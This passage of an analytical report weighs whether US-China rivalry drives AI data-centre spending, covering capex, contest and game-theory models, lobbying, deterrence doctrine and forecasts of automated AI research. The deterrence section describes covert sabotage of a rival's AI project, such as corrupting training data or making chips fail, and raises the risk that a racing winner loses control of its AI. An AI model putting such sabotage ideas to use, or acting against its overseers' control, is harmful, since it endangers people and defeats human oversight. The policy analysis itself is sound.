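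Some developers also think that whoever leads at the right moment will stay ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. A company that believes this has a reason to outspend its nearest competitor, whatever country that competitor is from.

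### How the companies pay

Capital spending now exceeds the cash that most of these companies generate. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of about −$45 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. Meta's quarterly free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012. Finance.ua puts Amazon's free cash flow at −$33.5 billion for the quarter, while Amazon reports −$42.4 billion over twelve months.

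The companies have enough income. Amazon's operations brought in $37.6 billion more over those twelve months than over the previous twelve, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall includes a one-time $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, and it still holds $265 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

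Even so, Alphabet and Meta are raising outside money. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new stock. It plans to sell $85 billion of securities in all, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with backing from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Meta said in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Microsoft, in contrast, repaid $4.85 billion of debt during the quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* (2026).

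Investors have begun to resist the spending. After the results, Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent and Amazon's 7 percent, and the four companies together lost almost $900 billion in market value. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler, or very large cloud company, to announce a capex cut within six months. The figure was 30 percent in October, according to *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. A record 38 percent thought companies were overinvesting, and only 16 percent wanted them to invest more.

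The survey covers 169 investors. Total capex could still rise if one company cut its own, since Amazon and Alphabet still plan large increases for 2027. Finance.ua also reports that SpaceX plans to raise its capex from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for the Colossus data centers. If SpaceX can finance even half of that increase, it would offset a large cut by another company.

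Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, and says it will raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. It set this limit because of the cost and availability of money, while Chinese developers were close behind the American ones. A similar limit at one of the four largest spenders would be strong evidence against the claim that US-China competition drives the spending.

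Companies regularly borrow to build when orders exceed what they can deliver, so negative cash flow does not by itself show that US-China rivalry drives the spending, although a company racing for a strategic prize would also spend more than it earns. The late deliveries that held down Microsoft's capex suggest that it would have spent more if it could. Customer orders and competition between American firms seem enough to explain most of the current budgets, although neither is proof that the investment will pay off.

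### What one more rival adds

A standard economic model of contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, gives a rough idea of how much one more competitor should matter. Suppose n companies compete for a single prize worth V. Company i spends xᵢ, total spending is X, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Its expected profit is then

V · xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

The company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. If all the companies are equal, each spends X/n, and solving the equation gives

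X = V(n − 1)/n.

With five American companies, total spending is 0.80V. Adding one equal Chinese rival raises it by about 4 percent, to 0.83V. Four percent of the four largest spenders' 2026 capex would be about $30 billion, less than the estimated cost of one gigawatt at Abilene.

Even this overstates the effect on the United States, because the total includes the Chinese rival's spending. Each American company now has a smaller chance of winning and cuts its spending from 0.16V to about 0.14V. Together the five spend 0.69V, 13 percent less than before.

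| Contest | Total spending | Spending in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 0.80V | 0.80V |
| The same five and one equal Chinese rival | 0.83V | 0.69V |
| The same six, if the prize is worth 2V to each | 1.67V | 1.39V |
| One American and one Chinese state project, if the prize is worth 2V to each | 1.00V | 0.50V |

Spending is proportional to the value of the prize, so US-China rivalry matters much more if it changes that value. If both governments thought AI was worth twice its commercial value, for instance because it would decide a war, and passed the extra value on to their companies through subsidies or contracts, total spending would double.

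Merging the companies reduces spending, because a single American project no longer has to outspend four domestic competitors. To spend as much as the five companies together did without China, it would have to value the prize at 3.2V. Aschenbrenner's state project would therefore have to put a very high value on the military stakes or have some reason to build that the model leaves out, such as a fixed deadline.

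In the model, whether a Chinese company competes also depends on its costs. A rival that had to pay at least 25 percent more for the same chance of winning would maximize its profit by spending nothing, and total spending would stay at 0.80V. Aschenbrenner estimated a two- to threefold cost handicap for Huawei's chips. At that handicap, a company interested only in profit would stay out, and a rival would enter only if the Chinese government valued the prize well above V.

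These figures are illustrative. The model assumes equal rivals and one winner, and it treats the losers' spending as wasted. But a data center can still serve customers if its owner's AI model comes second. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading AI models to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them. If he is right, companies are competing for shares of a growing market, and their spending depends more on customers than on the number of rivals. The single-winner assumption is closer to the view in Anthropic's pitch. The model also leaves out panic and prestige, either of which could make a foreign competitor matter more than a domestic one of the same strength.

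### How companies have used the race in Washington

If competition with China adds little to the companies' budgets, something else must explain why China features so prominently in their public statements. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, traces the argument that the US is in an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the moment to the space race.

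Companies soon used the comparison with China to argue against regulation. Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had been trying to win the Chinese government's favor two years earlier, warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

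Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the Pentagon, cited competition with China when they pressed for larger AI budgets. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

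That is a large increase for a supplier, but small compared with the buildout. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle now spend about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, according to PYMNTS, so the Pentagon's entire 2024 request would cover less than one day of their spending. In these years, the race argument brought some companies valuable contracts but financed little computing capacity.

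The argument also led to the export controls of October 2022. Some people who worked on the controls had studied catastrophic risks from AI, and their views spread further in the Biden administration after ChatGPT appeared. Transformer notes that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, supported two of the think tanks involved, CSET and RAND. This part of the history is harder to explain as corporate lobbying, because the controls cost Nvidia sales and the foundation was concerned about global catastrophe.

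In January 2025, the day after Wang attended Trump's inauguration, Scale AI told Trump in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a five-point plan. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), OpenAI warned the White House in March of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress did not enact it.

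In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the United States had been adding. Each year's additions would have supplied as much power as the entire cluster Aschenbrenner projected for 2030 would need. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. It also asked for a federal tax credit for chip factories to be extended to data centers.

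OpenAI needed that electricity for its customers and its own research whether or not China was building power plants, and citing China was a good way to ask for it. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, says there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This history shows that companies benefited from the argument, but not how often officials would have refused the same requests without it.

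### What happened after DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost only about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

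The largest spenders did not cut their plans. Microsoft had said on January 3 that it would spend about $80 billion in its fiscal year ending in June, and it kept to that plan. Meta announced $60–65 billion on January 24, before the fall in share prices. In early February, Alphabet announced $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion. The plans totaled roughly $320 billion, although Microsoft's covered a different twelve months. The four companies spent $413 billion in 2025, including $128 billion at Amazon.

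If the companies saw themselves as racing China, DeepSeek's R1 should have alarmed them into spending more. Capex did rise 84 percent in 2025, but Microsoft and Meta had set their plans before the alarm over R1, and companies need more than a few weeks to plan a data center. There was no obvious jump in capex growth afterward either. Capex should rise by roughly three-quarters in 2026, as cloud revenue accelerates.

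Executives attributed their spending plans to demand. Satya Nadella of Microsoft cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Jassy argued that cheaper AI would lead customers to spend more on it overall. The executives had an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders, but later cloud growth supports their explanation.

American cloud companies can now sell access to Chinese models. Amazon lists two of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, among the latest additions to Bedrock. When a customer runs Kimi K3 there, Amazon earns money from its own data centers. These models probably put downward pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, which would make developing a leading model less profitable but increase demand for the computing power to run models. Without a Chinese AI industry, American developers might invest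 somewhat more and American cloud companies somewhat less.

The release had a more visible effect on politics. It prompted new calls for deregulation, and within two months OpenAI was warning the White House that China meant to overtake the United States. This is roughly what Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors' account would predict. But the episode is weak evidence about companies' motives, because a company that feared Chinese competition might already have been planning to buy as much as suppliers could deliver.

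### Selling chips to the rival

Chip makers have used the race to argue for selling to China. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called the export controls a failure. He argued that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that the United States would do better if the world's developers, including China's, built on American technology.

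In late 2025 Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft, which buys those chips, supported the bill. Congress left it out of that year's defense legislation, and Trump allowed Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

Both companies said their position would help the United States win, and each position also suited the company's business. The pattern supports the lobbying explanation, but it doesn't prove that either company was insincere. It is unclear whether chip sales slow China's own chip industry or strengthen its AI developers, and people tend to believe arguments they profit from.

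The government's decision to allow the sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue is more informative than the companies' arguments. If Washington believed that a small lead in compute would decide a military contest, it probably wouldn't give up some of that lead for a share of revenue. It might have accepted Huang's argument that the sales would keep China dependent. If it didn't, the decision suggests that in late 2025 it valued compute much as a company would. While chips are scarce, the sales also move capacity from American data centers to Chinese ones without adding much to the world total, unless the extra revenue leads manufacturers to expand.

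### Why a self-serving argument can still matter

The race argument could be true even though companies benefit from it. An electricity company would profit from warning of a power shortage, but the shortage might be real. Transformer accepts that some of the argument's advocates sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

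This is a substantial concession to Aschenbrenner, whose case for government spending beyond what the market would support depends on such a point being near. The remaining disagreement is about how near it is and whether China is really trying to reach it first, and the history of lobbying can't resolve either question.

An argument about China can also change what companies build even if it is false or exaggerated. If an official approves a power plant because of China, the plant produces the same electricity whether or not China is racing. Without a foreign rival, companies would still ask for permits and tax credits, but they would talk more about jobs and investment. Rivalry adds only the projects that officials would otherwise have rejected or approved later. This supports the siting claim more than the spending claim.

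Commercial motives and competition with China could become harder to separate if private money runs short. Companies that can finance their data centers from revenue and bonds need the US government's permission more than its money. If investors force the cuts that half of the surveyed fund managers expect, public money would become much more valuable to these companies, which have already spent years asking the government for help against China. If the government made up the shortfall, it would be paying for data centers that private investors had declined to finance.

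## The argument that rivalry could lead to restraint instead

Instead of building more data centers, a government that fears a rival's AI could threaten to sabotage the rival's largest project, choose not to race because racing would endanger its own survival, or negotiate limits on both sides. These responses rest on the same belief that motivates Aschenbrenner's state project, that superintelligence could decide the balance of power. But a limit on the most dangerous training runs could still leave most of the buildout in place.

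### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could complete a bid for AI dominance, because the other would wreck it first. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. Schmidt and Wang had earlier been prominent advocates of competing with China.

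Suppose the United States starts a state project to build superintelligence. If the project succeeds, China can no longer defend itself against the United States. If the Americans lose control of their AI, it threatens China too. China therefore has reason to stop the project before it finishes, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If each government expects the other to stop its project, neither gains much by starting one.

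The attacks could begin covertly, with spies reading developers' messages and insiders or hackers corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the victim might not recognize the sabotage. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

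All this makes a single giant cluster a liability. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the program housed in a desert compound that satellites could easily spot and missiles could destroy. Building the compound underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center, push the cost to several hundred billion dollars and make it very hard to add chips later.

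But a government could respond to this danger by dispersing its compute. Ten 1 GW sites hold as many chips as one 10 GW site, and an attacker would have to hit all ten. Training one model across them would be harder, though. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't want less compute overall. They expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, and they want the United States to manufacture more. Their strategy would discourage a state project while leaving companies free to keep building.

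Deterrence stays stable only if each side knows what the other would consider intolerable and how it would respond, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both sides also have to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to retaliation. They also want governments to stop chip smuggling, build data centers far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services.

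That distinction is hard to make from outside because companies train models and serve customers in the same buildings. A Chinese analyst could estimate the power of Colossus 2 without learning what its chips were computing. A government that attacked on suspicion might destroy an ordinary business, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either government would carry out the threat of sabotage. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. Bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They also cite Peter Wildeford, a critic who wrote a 2025 response with Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and colleagues point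 out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Rendall and colleagues concede that a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of sabotage may therefore be credible only late in the race, after most of the data centers have been built.

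Stronger security at American AI companies, which Aschenbrenner urges, would also leave China with fewer options short of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible anyway, partly because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

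Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already exists. If they are right, it has not yet discouraged companies from building ever larger single sites. The companies may not believe the threat, or they may assume it doesn't apply to commercial sites.

### Why a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contends that two assumptions used to argue for a race to superintelligence instead argue against one. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed opponent. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival.

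If both assumptions hold, racing could start a war before anyone wins the race. If the rival can steal the leader's work, it will keep pace and the leader will gain little; otherwise, it has reason to attack. The United States could avoid this dilemma if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then the main reason for racing would disappear. It could try to hide its progress, but that is hard with a project this large. China might also refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

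A race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could presumably defeat its owner's as well. And for the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave little time to develop safeguards.

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe arises if the winner keeps control of the superintelligence. Whoever commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over domestic opponents as over foreign ones, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

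Some critics reject the claim that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a race is less likely to cause a war, but there is also less reason to race. Others doubt that governments are well informed. If officials think superintelligence is science fiction, they will neither attack a rival's project nor hold back their own out of fear.

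Aschenbrenner accepts both assumptions and still wants to race. He thinks a large American lead would reduce the danger, because the United States could use part of it for safety work and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China tolerated it without attacking and an American government was willing to give up some of its lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

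Of the three dangers, power concentration is probably the weakest reason to expect restraint. It would be terrible for citizens, but the leaders deciding whether to race might expect to command the superintelligence themselves. The Chinese government, which already rules without elections, has even less reason to worry about it.

Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American effort to stay ahead in technology, which they think can continue. A government that accepted their argument could cancel a state project and still approve every power plant Amazon or Microsoft requested, so the argument, like MAIM, counts mainly against the state-project claim.

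### Two versions of the same game

Whether the two governments could agree on restraint depends largely on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Two tables of invented payoffs illustrate this. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

If racing alone brings a great prize, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

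| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would get 10 if both held back.

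If racing alone is too dangerous to be worth much, the game is a stag hunt:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. The only change is that the payoff for racing alone falls from 12 to 2, so neither side now wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. Mutual racing is still stable, because a country that stops alone gets 0. Katzke and Futerman, who use these payoffs, call the game a trust dilemma.

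They add that the trust doesn't have to be complete. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

This low threshold depends on assigning a payoff of zero to a country that holds back while its rival races. If superintelligence is decisive, that outcome could be far worse. With a payoff of −50 and everything else unchanged, the United States would need to be about 86 percent sure that China would hold back too. But if a mutual race were almost as disastrous, at −45, the threshold would fall to about 38 percent. People who mainly fear losing control of AI see little difference between a mutual race and holding back alone, while people who mainly fear China see a very large one. The two groups could therefore agree on every technical fact about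 verification and still disagree about whether it was good enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same choice and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified calculation, a safe victory is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two equal rivals both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. If one could race while the other paused, and would win unless a catastrophe occurred, racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. That is more than 0.5 unless C is greater than about 2.3. A government would therefore pass up the opportunity only if it thought a catastrophe was more than twice as bad as victory is good.

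In the full model, a mutual pause becomes stable when the perceived harm from a catastrophe is great enough. In a middle range, the leader prefers to pause but the country behind keeps racing to catch up. Racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level, which makes restraint less likely if the best Chinese models really are only months behind.

Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the paper with Rendall, so the agreement among the three papers is less independent than it may look.

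Researchers at RAND, a think tank that often works for the Pentagon, have studied both possibilities. Roussel and colleagues credit *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with combining the two games in one model that includes the returns countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. Those returns make restraint more expensive, since compute already earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Root finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

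### Verification, cheating and the American lead

An arms agreement needs inspections that show compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that such inspections are easiest when military uses are clearly distinguishable from civilian ones and the technology is not already used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centers and nobody would depend on it yet.

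By 2026 this argument was harder to believe, because the largest data centers belonged to companies with paying customers. Inspectors could count buildings and chips from outside, but would probably need access to the computation itself to find a forbidden training run.

Better algorithms would make cheating easier over time. If they keep reducing the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a training run that needs a 1 GW site today will need only 100 MW in two years and 10 MW in four. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that algorithmic progress or training across several sites would make control harder.

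Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for a different reason. Tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking would trigger the pause, but militaries want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A skeptic quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* goes further, saying "there is no pause button" and calling a treaty nearly impossible to enforce.

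The payoff tables also treat the two countries as equals, so they leave out the possibility that both prefer restraint to a race but can't agree on the terms. A freeze at current levels would preserve America's large lead in compute, so China would have reason to refuse it. Equal limits would suit China better but would require the United States to give up most of its advantage.

### Calls for a slower pace and talks with China

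On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". In 2024, Amodei had wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", a position Katzke and Futerman criticized.

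Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States would continue to lead China.

Evaluators don't reduce the number of chips that companies buy, and weeks after the essay, Amazon and Alphabet were still planning larger budgets for 2027. Even a real pause in training new models might not reduce their purchases much, since the companies could use the chips to serve customers instead.

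Meanwhile, the two governments were discussing AI accidents. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out chip export controls. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to set up the alert system and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that Beijing shares Aschenbrenner's expectations. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

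The White House announcement gave no starting date for the AI incident channel and, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

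Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on November 18–19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

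None of these announced measures would limit chips, data centers or training runs. An incident channel could still make a war less likely, for example by letting one government explain that an AI agent had attacked a hospital by accident. But if it made competition safer, it would weaken one of Katzke and Futerman's reasons for giving up the race.

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if attempts to limit AI's abilities fail, and the planned exchange on testing is a small step toward it. They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it could start if Americans keep talking of a race. Neither government has yet seen an AI improve itself quickly without human help. A government that did might agree to limits it now refuses, or might decide that stopping had become too risky.

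## When AI research will be automated, and why the argument depends on it

If AI systems start doing AI research, a country that is a few months ahead could soon be very far ahead. Its AI would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI, and so on. A lead of a few months matters much less while people do most of the research.

This depends strongly on the pace of progress. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms now improve about 3.2-fold a year, and he expects automated researchers to make a decade of that progress in a single year. The table uses his figures to show how much more a country six months ahead could get from the same chips at different rates of progress.

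| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain in a year | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Twice today's | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Three times today's | 32-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Ten times today's | 100,000-fold | 320-fold |

At today's pace of algorithmic progress, the trailing country could make up for the delay with about twice as many chips. At ten times that pace, it would need about 320 times as many, which no government could build in time. This is why Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* calls a lead of months potentially decisive in a war. The calculation assumes that the trailing country can't copy or steal the leader's algorithms.

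In this account, automated researchers run on chips, so the supply of chips determines how many of them a country has, and they also need chips for their experiments. A government that expects automation within two or three years has reason to want as many chips as possible running by then. If automation is decades away, or only doubles the pace of research, the government can rely on the companies' ordinary growth.

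### The timetable behind the race

In "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to match or exceed the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He considers their job easier to automate than most because all of it happens on computers. A researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, programs an experiment and interprets the result. Some of the past decade's biggest advances were very simple changes, such as adding a neural network layer's input back to its output.

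He then estimates how many automated researchers there could be. Based on past trends, he expects fleets of tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and that producing a token will cost about the same with future models as with 2024 models. This gives about 100 million human-equivalents, compared with a few hundred researchers at a leading company. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, for example a million copies at 100 times human speed.

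These assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If the estimate is 100 times too high, a company would still have a million researchers. It is less certain how much they could accomplish. Aschenbrenner expects them to speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, far less than their numbers might suggest, because they would have to share limited compute for experiments.

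He also describes a slower path. In 2026 or 2027, automated engineers with some blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later, AI does over 90 percent of the work and research is at least three times as fast. The tenfold speedup arrives in 2028 or 2029. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research cannot go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

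### Current forecasts

In 2024 these dates were far from the mainstream. In a Lawfare critique, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex work like their own by 2060. He argued that language models couldn't reason, and pointed to the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The best model scored 43 percent, compared with 84 percent for the average person.

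That evidence is out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original series of puzzles. Kannegieter could reply that a high score doesn't prove understanding, but he had used the low scores as evidence that AI lacked it. His worry about reliability holds up better, because an AI that occasionally invents a result and then builds on it can ruin a research project, even if most of its work is good. He was also right that policy should depend on when AI research will be automated. Ten more years would allow time for safety research and diplomacy, and would make desperate measures much harder to justify.

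Forecasts made in 2026 still differ by over twenty years, partly because they are about different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target date for an "automated AI researcher". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the odds that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave for an AI that could build its own successor without help. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests. Another is about a general system that can also direct a robot to assemble a model car.

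*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses the most demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI surveyed a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| Source | What is forecast | Date |
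|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that can fully do an AI researcher's job | end of 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "automated AI researcher" | March 2028 (target) |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
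| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

The late dates do not rule out early automation of AI research. An AI could design better AI but still be a mediocre lawyer, and then it would not meet FRI's definition. FRI also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The early dates come from people at companies that are raising money on the promise of such systems, and OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies often miss their goals.

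Forecasters have also considered the acceleration separately from the date. In a 2025 pilot study, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters whether growth in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. So a person could expect AI systems to be capable researchers by 2028 and still doubt that they would make AI improve much faster.

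Aschenbrenner's original 2027 date now looks somewhat early. His slower path is fairly close to the companies' expectations, but it has far less support from outside forecasters.

### What AI systems can do in research today

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives models the same tasks, and finds the human completion time at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Later measurements gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer show how good the best models are.

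The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's finding that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

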